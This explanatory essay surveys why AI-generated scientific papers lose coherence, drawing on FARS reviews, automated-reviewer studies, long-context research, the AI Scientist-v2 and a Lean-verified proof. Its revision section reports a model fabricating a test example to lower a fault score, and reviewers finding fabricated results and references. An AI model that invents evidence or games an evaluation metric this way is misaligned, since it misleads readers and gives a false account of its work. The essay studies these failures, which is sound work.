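Some of the measures also depend on convention. A legend or numbered steps can make a diagram easier to follow, yet both count as faults. Short papers need fewer cross-references, because a reader can find the only table without help. The developers of FARS set it up to write short papers, and length was only one of several tie-breakers in the matching.

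The two sets of papers also differed in file format. Oh and colleagues read the human papers from their source files but had to reconstruct 229 of the Agents4Science papers from PDFs. Any cross-reference that the reconstruction missed would count against the AI paper. In a check on 18 papers available in both forms, the reconstruction found a median of 20 headings, compared with 21 in the source, but a program that finds headings reliably can still miss references.

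### What human reviewers found in the FARS papers

Tang and colleagues' human reviews come closer to testing whether the parts of a paper agree. Fifty-five volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 FARS papers and could check each paper against its code, logs and raw results. The average scores out of 4 were 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution.

| Problem | Share of reviews that mention it |
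|---|---|
| Any weakness in the experiments | 92.9% |
| Flawed experimental design, such as unfair comparisons | 22.7% |
| Contradictory statements or numbers within the paper | 13.1% |
| Methods that don't exist or don't match the code | 7.8% |
| Fabricated results | 7.4% |
| Fabricated references | 5.7% |

Contradictions were still a problem in 2026, but reviewers complained far more often about too little evidence, such as tests on too few datasets. The figures are approximate because a language model sorted the comments into categories, and reviewers may have missed some contradictions. The developers also recruited the reviewers, though the low ratings don't suggest that this made the reviews generous.

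### A close reading of one FARS paper

*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the better papers from FARS, which did the research and produced most of the text. People verified the references and made minor edits. Three reviewers rated the paper 6, 6 and 4.

The subject is language models that answer a question from a long list of documents and tend to overlook those in the middle. An existing method measures how much attention the model pays to each document, moves the ones with the most attention to the end, and repeats this several times. FARS proposed that the repetition is necessary only because a document's position distorts the attention it gets. If so, one round with a correction for position should work as well as five without it. It tested two models:

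| Model | One round | One round with correction | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | 94.83% | 94.83% | 95.50% |
| YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k | 47.17% | 55.83% | 70.67% |

The correction made no difference to the first model and closed only 37% of the gap for the second, so the paper rejects its hypothesis. The paper is far more coherent than the GPT-3 article from 2022. It describes one method from beginning to end, the accuracy figures match across the abstract, tables and conclusion, and the averages in the tables are consistent with the rows.

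The paper has two small errors, neither of which affects its conclusions. Seven of the eight standard deviations in the tables use the usual formula for a sample, which divides by one less than the number of runs. The eighth divides by the number of runs, giving 0.71 instead of 0.87. The average position of the correct document after one round is 164.86 in one subsection and 164.85 in the next.

The methods section also repeats two sentences from the introduction almost word for word. Counting a symbol as one word, 37 of the 38 words in the methods version of the first sentence match the introduction. Both sentences would count as recycled under Oh and colleagues' rule.

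A gap between the methods and the results is more serious. For the first model, the program reordered the documents with a setting called "minimal-swap", which the paper never defines. The name suggests that it moves few documents. If it moved none, the results would be identical on all 600 questions whatever the correction did, and the finding of no effect would mean very little. However, FARS chose its settings using the same questions, so it would presumably have picked a setting that helped if it had tried one, but the paper doesn't list which settings it tried.

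The conclusion is also broader than the experiment supports. FARS estimated the effect of position from the documents in each prompt. If the estimate was poor, some of the distortion would remain after the correction, and further rounds might help by removing it. The result for the second model therefore shows that this correction fell short, while the title makes a claim about position correction in general. The abstract, however, limits the result to "the tested setting".

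The six measures would detect the repeated passage, which is the least important of these problems, but they cannot detect an undefined term or an overstated conclusion.

### Revising a paper to lower its score

Oh and colleagues also tested whether a model could repair the faults. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, revised the AI papers for three rounds under several sets of instructions. Some sets contained only a general request to improve the paper. Another listed the detected faults and their locations for the model to fix. The researchers' own system, SciSlopHarness, also gave the model such a list, but a second model then checked each changed paragraph against the original paper, the experiment records and the code, and reversed any change they did not support.

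For each version, they calculated how far the revised papers' average was from the human average on each measure, and added up the six distances:

| Revision | Total distance from the human averages |
|---|---|
| None | 1.78 |
| General request to improve (best of three versions) | 1.40 |
| List of faults to fix | 2.31 |
| List of faults, with changes checked against the records | 0.52 |

The plain list of faults made the total worse because the model overcorrected. The revised papers ended up 0.66 below the human average on cross-section references. In one conclusion, the model added references to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which were only pointers. In another paper, it removed a repeated sentence along with the citations to four earlier works.

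The worst case was a paper with no concrete example. The model fabricated a test question about a rubber ball falling five meters, along with answers and numbers, none of which appeared in the research records. This improved the paper's score for the evidence gap from 1 to 0. The checked version stated that it had only aggregate results and no individual examples.

A low score is informative only if nobody has tried to lower it, because a model given the six definitions could produce a paper that scores better than human-written papers on several measures without any improvement in its reasoning.

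The checked revisions were more honest, but part of their advantage comes from the test itself. A paper received half credit for stating that it had no examples, which was not an option in the scoring of the human papers. Only the checked version could edit images, so the others could not improve their diagrams. The distances come from the same six measures, so they can't show that an expert would find the revised papers better argued. When Oh and colleagues removed the checking step, the scores moved even closer to the human averages, but 23% of the revision rounds broke a basic rule, such as keeping all the reported numbers and citations.

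### Can AI reviewers find a broken argument?

A language model that reads the whole paper might detect faults that simple counts miss. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested this in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* by inserting faults into papers. In their account, a paper is sound only if its method produces its results, the results support the conclusions, and the conclusions support the main findings.

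In one test, a model altered 133 accepted papers by breaking one logical link at a time, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or claiming an improvement that no experiment had measured. The test also included harmless changes for comparison, such as switching between American and British spelling. A dozen automated reviewers then reviewed the original and altered versions. No reviewer's score, tone or number of comments on soundness changed significantly more in response to broken logic than to harmless changes.

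Those reviewers used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, and later models have done better in some cases. At Agents4Science, AI reviewers found that one paper named two different genes as its top biomarker and that another gave the same statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Human readers tend to miss contradictions like these. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also called one submission "technically flawless", while a human expert suspected that the paper either had unfinished experiments or reported only the favorable results.

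A University of Virginia researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 invent a study for *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026). The fake paper claimed to use gene activity to work out how proteins fold, and it had professional figures, a theorem and 35 real references unrelated to the claims they were cited for. In a new chat, the same model recommended a strong reject and explained why the parts of the method didn't fit together. This is encouraging, but the paper was deliberately absurd, so its faults were easier to find than an undefined setting would be.

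Comparisons of AI and human reviewers give mixed results. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human one for 48.6% of papers from Nature journals, although the AI reviewers' individual points were correct less often than the human reviewers'. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that its automated reviewer agreed with human assessments about as well as human reviewers agree with each other. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that AI scores for ICLR papers were higher than human scores and predicted acceptance less well. The comparison on acceptance somewhat favors human reviewers, because the conference bases its decisions largely on their reviews.

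Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers gave papers higher scores after a model had improved the style but not the science. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that such reviewers favor AI-written papers and reward confident overclaiming. The FARS papers may have benefited from this, since an automated reviewer gave them an average of 5.00, compared with 3.23 from human reviewers. However, only 1.8% of the papers reached 6 with the automated reviewer, compared with 11.4% with human reviewers, though most of the papers that reached 6 with humans had only one human review.

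In a test called MLReplicate, automated review accepted 10 of 37 papers by AI agents. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), more than half of the accepted papers contained fabricated or unsupported claims.

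## Why long text fell apart, and what was predicted

Researchers and critics have offered five main explanations for why language models wrote papers that didn't hold together. Each implies a different remedy, and developers have since tried them all, so the years after 2020 are a rough test of the explanations.

| Explanation | What should help if it is right |
|---|---|
| The context window was too short | A longer window |
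| The model made poor use of distant text | Better use of what is already in the window |
| Training rewarded the next token more than the whole | Training that rewards whole answers |
| There was no plan and no revision | An outline and a second pass over the draft |
| There was no experiment behind the words | Real results to report |

The test is only rough because new models usually combined several of these changes.

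### A window too short

A full paper did not fit in GPT-3's context window, so the model usually wrote the conclusion without being able to see the methods section. Arram Sabeti, an early GPT-3 user who wrote *The Generative Age*, had the same problem with fiction. When Sabeti deleted the earlier parts of long stories to make room for more text, GPT-3 lost track of what had happened.

This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2's prostate cancer abstract and Galactica's answer about giraffes contradicted themselves well within the window.

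Context windows have grown much larger since then. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced in February 2024, could take in a million tokens, enough for about 150 papers of 5,000 words. Model outputs grew more slowly. GPT-4o had a window of 128,000 tokens but could write only up to 2,000 words at a time. In their LongWriter experiments, Bai and colleagues traced this limit to fine-tuning, which had included few long answers. After they added 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words, their own model could write more than 10,000 words. By August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 could produce up to 128,000 tokens in one answer, including its reasoning.

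The short context window was a real obstacle to writing a full paper, but models no longer have it. Contradictions have become less common, though the reviews of the FARS papers showed that they still occur.

### Poor use of distant text

A model can also have the earlier text in its window and make little use of it. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*. They shuffled, reversed or removed words at various distances back in a trained model's context and measured how much worse it predicted the next word. The model used about 200 tokens of context, but word order mattered only within the nearest 50. From the words further back, it used little more than the general topic.

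A memory of this kind would retain that the invented insomnia abstract from the first section is about sleep and melatonin, but lose that 84 was the number of participants. Many of the generated papers are similarly on topic throughout but inconsistent in the details. However, Khandelwal and colleagues tested an LSTM, the older type of network with a single running memory. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers, which can refer back to each token in the window directly, so they might have done better.

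In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) used books to test transformers with context windows of up to 8,192 tokens. Text more than about 2,000 tokens back improved the prediction of only a few tokens, mainly ones the model could copy, such as a name that had appeared earlier. It did not help the model pick out the real continuation of a passage from several candidates.

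Chat models had a related weakness. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, did best when that document came first:

| Position of the document with the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First | 75.8% |
| Tenth | 53.8% |
| Last | 63.2% |
| No documents at all | 56.1% |

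The model did slightly worse when the answer was in the middle of the text than when it had nothing to read. A paper's methods and results are also in the middle, so a model with this weakness would tend not to use them when it wrote the conclusion.

This explanation predicted that longer context windows would help less than hoped unless models also learned to use them, and that is what happened in 2023. Models then quickly got better at finding facts in long texts. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro could retrieve more than 99% of the facts planted in very long texts. But in such tests the model is asked to look for the fact, while to avoid contradicting itself it has to recall the right earlier sentence at the right moment without being asked.

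### Training on the next token

The training objective does reward consistency, but the reward is tiny. Suppose an abstract of 230 tokens gives its sample size a second time, and a better model raises the probability of the right number from 0.05 to 0.9. The average log probability per token then rises by

$$\frac{1}{230}\ln\frac{0.9}{0.05}\approx 0.0126$$

Getting the sample size right would lower the GPT-2 abstract generator's perplexity from 14.9 to 14.7. In a full paper of 6,700 tokens, the same correction would lower perplexity by only 0.04%, so a developer who tracked only perplexity would hardly notice it.

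In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen drew from much the same observation the hopeful conclusion that the training objective was adequate and the models were too small. On this view, a model first learns spelling, grammar and common phrases because they offer the largest gains. Further gains then have to come from rarer and harder things, such as keeping facts straight over a long passage.

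The rival view was that developers should reward whole answers. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tried this with GPT-3. OpenAI had people rank complete answers to the same prompt, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then trained GPT-3 further to produce answers that the second model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%.

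That is strong evidence that the objective mattered, since the preferred model was less than a hundredth the size of the other. It is weaker evidence about papers, because most of the answers were short and a person ranking two answers may overlook a contradiction in either.

### No plan and no revision

A person writing a paper knows roughly what it will say and can revise the methods section after seeing the results, whereas GPT-3 produced its tokens in order and could not change them afterward.

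*Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) is a good test of how much this mattered, because it added planning and revision to GPT-3 without retraining it. The program writes stories of more than 2,000 words in four stages:

1. From a short premise, GPT-3 writes a setting, a list of characters and an outline.
2. It drafts the story passage by passage. Each prompt combines the relevant part of the plan with a summary of earlier events and the most recent text.
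3. For each passage it writes several candidates, and other models choose the one that best fits the story so far and the outline.
4. An editing step looks for contradictions in facts about the characters, such as someone's job, and corrects them.

Readers compared the results with stories of similar length that GPT-3 had written without these stages. With the stages, the share of stories with a coherent overall plot was 14 percentage points higher, and the share that stayed relevant to the premise was 20 points higher. Both sets came from the same model, so GPT-3's weights can't have been the only cause of the weaker stories.

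When Yang and colleagues removed one stage at a time, they found that planning and choosing among candidates both mattered, while editing made little difference to the ratings. This is less encouraging for science, because an inconsistent sample size can ruin a paper, whereas readers can still enjoy a story that is inconsistent about a minor character's job.

Sabeti had found part of the same method by experiment. GPT-3 could summarize a long section of a story, and the summary took up much less of the context window. Sabeti expected that repeating this would allow much longer stories.

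### No experiment behind the words

The numbers in a real study agree largely because they describe the same events. If 84 people enroll, no more than 84 can finish. GPT-3 invented its numbers, so there were no real events to keep them consistent.

This explanation predicts that contradictions will become rarer once a system runs the study and copies the numbers from its records. The FARS paper from the previous section fits this prediction, since its main figures agreed with one another, while those in the GPT-3 joke article did not. But the two systems used models several years apart, so we can't attribute the whole difference to running the experiments.

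A paper can be coherent without any experiment behind it, as the invented potassium trial showed, and a paper with real results can include an interpretation that they don't support. So the lack of an experiment explains why the 2022 papers were false better than it explains why they were incoherent. A longer context window or a better plan might have given Ayache and Omand's article one method instead of six, but the scores in its table would still have been made up.

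### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, who had defended Galactica, argued in talks in 2023 that models of this kind would always fail on long text. Suppose each token has a chance $e$ of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, from which it can't return. If the chances are independent, the probability that a text of $n$ tokens stays acceptable is

$$P=(1-e)^n$$

With a chance of 0.1% per token, the formula gives:

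| Length | Share of texts still on track |
|---|---|
| 250 tokens (an abstract) | 78% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% |
| 2,048 tokens (GPT-3's window) | 13% |
| 6,700 tokens (a full paper) | 0.12% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005% |

LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. His argument matched people's experience at the time, when abstracts often seemed fine but full papers did not. It was also plausible that mistakes would build up as a model wrote. During its original training, a model always continues text from its training data, which people mostly wrote. When it generates, it continues its own text, including any mistakes, and one mistake may lead to another.

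But the formula assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of all subjects and has a 0.2% chance of an error per token on the other half. The average chance is still 0.1%, but half of the texts reach 10,000 tokens without an error, about 11,000 times as many as in the table. Real errors also cluster. A model is much more likely to get a sample size or a definition wrong than a token such as "of", and a model that is good at a subject will get most sample sizes and definitions right.

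The other assumption, that a text can't recover, is weaker still. In a story that Sabeti made with GPT-3, a man tells Death that he died of cold in a summer flood. Death objects that there was no flood. Near the end, the man admits that he started the flood himself in order to meet Death, which makes the apparent contradiction part of the plot. (Sabeti chose each continuation from several options, so the recovery was partly his doing.) When a paper gives a second, conflicting sample size, its author can't invent an explanation for it, but can notice the mistake and correct it.

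Models have also learned to re-examine their own steps and try other approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this behavior in R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on problems with known answers, rewarding it mainly for a correct final answer. During training, the model's written reasoning grew to thousands of tokens, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. If every extra token had simply added a risk of irreversible failure, the longer answers should have been less accurate.

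Outside checking can change the arithmetic just as much. A text of 10,000 tokens consists of 40 passages of 250 tokens. Suppose a perfect checker spots every passage that goes wrong, and the model may write each passage up to $k$ times. The chance that the whole text stays on track is

$$P=\left(1-(1-0.999^{250})^k\right)^{40}$$

| Attempts allowed per passage | Whole text on track |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% |
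| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 98% |

The model has the same error rate in every row. It needs a checker that can tell good passages from bad ones, but no such checker exists for most scientific prose. In the earlier tests, both readers and automatic judges often missed contradictions.

LeCun's formula remains a fair description of some failures. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a given system's success rate on mostly software tasks fell as the tasks got longer, roughly as if the system had a constant chance of failing in each minute. The mistake was to assume that neither training nor correction could lower the error rate. LeCun could reply that a model learning to check its own work amounts to the redesign he asked for, but R1-Zero still generates one token at a time.

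### What people expected in 2020

Branwen expected larger models to keep improving, in reasoning as well as style, but Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did not. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in August 2020, they wrote that "incoherence is a constant companion" of GPT-3, as it had been of GPT-2. They tested GPT-3 with short stories that needed common sense. In one, a person at a party stirs lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 wrote that the cigarette kept falling on the floor, and then that "he" decided to start the Cremation Association of North America. In another, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

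Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 had learned how words relate to other words and nothing about the world. They predicted that more data would make such a model more fluent but would not "make for trustworthy intelligence". Their sample was small because OpenAI had not given them access to the model, and a colleague who had access ran the tests for them.

They also considered the best reply to their examples, which is that GPT-3 had the knowledge and the first prompt failed to bring it out. When they reworded the juice question as a choice between "dangerous" and "safe", GPT-3 answered correctly. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a serious problem for someone who wants help with a paper, because an author who has to know the right answer to recognize a good prompt gains little from the model.

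In *GPT-3* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, a keen user of GPT-2, found its successor disappointing. The blogger called it "just a bigger GPT-2", noted that extra examples in the prompt hardly helped after the first on one set of tests, and saw few reasons to expect strong abstract reasoning from a very large language model. In a later comment, nostalgebraist stood by most of this but withdrew some points, including the confidence that large models behave like small ones. The blogger had also assumed that nobody would use prompting as a practical method, and was surprised when OpenAI decided to sell access to GPT-3 on that basis.

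Sabeti's view was between these: GPT-3 was coherent for only "a paragraph or two", but a person could get surprisingly good results by generating several paragraphs and keeping the best. Sabeti's program offered twelve continuations at each step, and toward the end of one story Sabeti typically went through 60 to 120 before accepting one. GPT-3 was better at writing the next event than at following an overall plot. Sabeti expected that AI would eventually create work that human intervention could not improve.

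AI researchers surveyed in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues) expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026 and a bestselling book by 2049. In *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), the Japanese systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed the goal of building an AI system that could do science as well as the best human scientists by 2050. A generated paper that could get through peer review, a much smaller step toward that goal, came only four years later.

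### The AI Scientist-v2

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does machine-learning research and writes it up. The team, led by the Japanese company Sakana AI, sent three of the system's papers to a workshop at the AI conference ICLR, and one scored high enough to be accepted.

The system supplies much of what GPT-3 lacked. It proposes ideas and searches the literature to see whether they are new. It then runs experiments in four stages: a simple prototype, tuning, the main study, and tests that remove one component at a time to see whether it mattered. At each stage it writes and runs several versions of the code. It marks a version as faulty if the program crashes or a second model finds the graphs unclear or misleading. It then either repairs a faulty version or develops a good one further. It repeats the best experiments to calculate averages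 and standard deviations. Finally, it writes the paper in one pass, and a model trained to reason step by step goes over the draft.

The successful paper is about "compositional generalization", the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. It tested whether penalizing large jumps between a network's internal states from one step to the next during training would improve this ability. The paper reports that the penalty brought no significant improvement on invented arithmetic expressions and sometimes did harm.

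Several conditions were favorable, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (March 2026) gives most of the details. The researchers kept the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit the papers. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Its theme was ideas that had not worked, which suited a negative result. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they reviewed were generated but not which ones.

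The paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. The researchers had decided beforehand to withdraw any paper that succeeded, so it was never published. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the organizers therefore skipped their final review, at which they could in theory still have rejected it. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it.

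Three papers are too few to measure how good the system was. If each had only a 20% chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would succeed 49% of the time:

$$1-0.8^3=0.488$$

On the other hand, if each paper had been as good as the average submission, with a 70% chance of success, at least two of the three would have succeeded 78% of the time. The actual result, one success out of three, is compatible with either possibility.

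Yamada and colleagues, who built the system, reported that the successful paper didn't make clear which part of the network the penalty applied to, had inaccurate figure captions, and may have used overlapping data for training and testing. Sakana AI also reported that the system had credited the LSTM to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. The team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

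Unlike the conference that accepted "Rooter" without review, the workshop had reviewers who engaged with the argument. They praised the paper for identifying the difficulties clearly but complained that it gave too little reason to expect the penalty to work.

The same team used their automated reviewer to score papers written with models from GPT-4 onward. Papers from newer models scored higher, and the model's release date explained about half of the variation in scores. This supports the prediction of steady improvement, but the scores came from a program, and newer models differ in training as well as size.

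### Longer tasks

Tasks that take people many hours also test whether a model can stay on course. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, whereas *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (March 2026) had still cited an estimate of seven months.

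Under Ord's constant failure rate, a system with an even chance of finishing a 27-hour task would finish a one-hour task 97% of the time and a 100-hour task about 8% of the time. The decline that LeCun described still occurs, but it sets in at much longer task lengths.

These tasks are mostly software, and a program can run correctly even if the report attached to it is badly written. They are also easier to check than prose, because a model can run its code and try again if it fails. Sabeti's "paragraph or two" was accurate for GPT-3 in 2020, but a model that can complete a day's work is well past that limit. The person who chose among the outputs is also less necessary now wherever a test can choose instead.

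### What a proof checker settles

In six OpenAI papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes of spaces. The papers total about 465 pages, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026). In 2022, by contrast, GPT-3 could not stick to one method throughout a short article.

The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and mathematicians study a four-dimensional version of it. Two spaces are topologically the same if a continuous, reversible map connects them. They are smoothly the same if the map and its reverse are also smooth, with no sharp corners or infinitely steep places. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function $y=x^3$. The function is smooth and its reverse,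 the cube root, is continuous, but the cube root is infinitely steep at zero, so the map meets only the topological condition.

The conjecture stated that any smooth space that is topologically a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to the ordinary one. A single exception disproves it, but the proof has to rule out every possible smooth equivalence between that space and the ordinary sphere. Mathematicians do this with an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two smoothly equivalent spaces. If it differs, the spaces are not equivalent.

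The model's main result has a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, every step of a proof has to follow by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Take a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. It starts with $m=2a$ and $n=2b$ and concludes that

$$m+n=2a+2b=2(a+b)$$

Suppose a model wrote $n=2b+1$ halfway through a proof, changing the meaning of $n$ much as a generated paper changes its sample size. A hurried reader might miss the error. Lean's kernel would reject the step because $n$ still has its original meaning, even if the error came ten thousand lines later.

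Lean therefore handles the problem that most of the readers and detectors in earlier sections failed to solve. A person who checks a long paper for contradictions has to remember one claim while reading another. A Lean proof must specify exactly what each step relies on, so the kernel doesn't need to compare every pair of claims. Lean is also a nearly ideal checker in the sense of the compounding-error calculation, because a model can fail at a step a thousand times and keep only the attempt that passes, without affecting the finished proof.

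Writing style doesn't affect whether a proof passes Lean's check, but a single gap makes it fail. Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement it receives, so people still have to read that statement and its definitions to make sure it expresses the question they care about. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. They also have to look for unproved assumptions, since Lean lets an author mark a step as accepted without proof. According to GeekRadar, a public report on this proof found no such steps and only Lean's standard axioms.

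The Lean proof covers one exotic sphere, which is enough for the disproof. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many, among other results that the formal proof leaves out. The lead paper reaches the main result using an invariant from knot theory, while the Lean proof counts monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations from physics. 杨 reports that OpenAI describes the papers as unpolished research material and warns that some of the results without a formal proof may have problems.

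The result is hard to reconcile with the doubts raised in 2020. nostalgebraist saw little reason to expect strong abstract reasoning from a very large language model, and Marcus and Davis thought such models only stitched together variations on text they had seen. Branwen's forecast that models would keep improving was much more accurate, but it was not cleanly tested. The sceptics had been writing about models trained only to predict text, and developers have since added long reasoning, tool use and rewards for correct answers.

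Marcus and Davis had a stronger case when they warned against trusting a model because it writes well. Mathematicians now apply that rule to proofs in their own specialty. Kim Morrison, who helped develop the invariant that the lead paper uses, was delighted by the news but noted in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that this route had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has published a plan for writing one and invited others to use their AIs to work on the missing steps.

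Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean, because no proof can show that a trial's patients existed.
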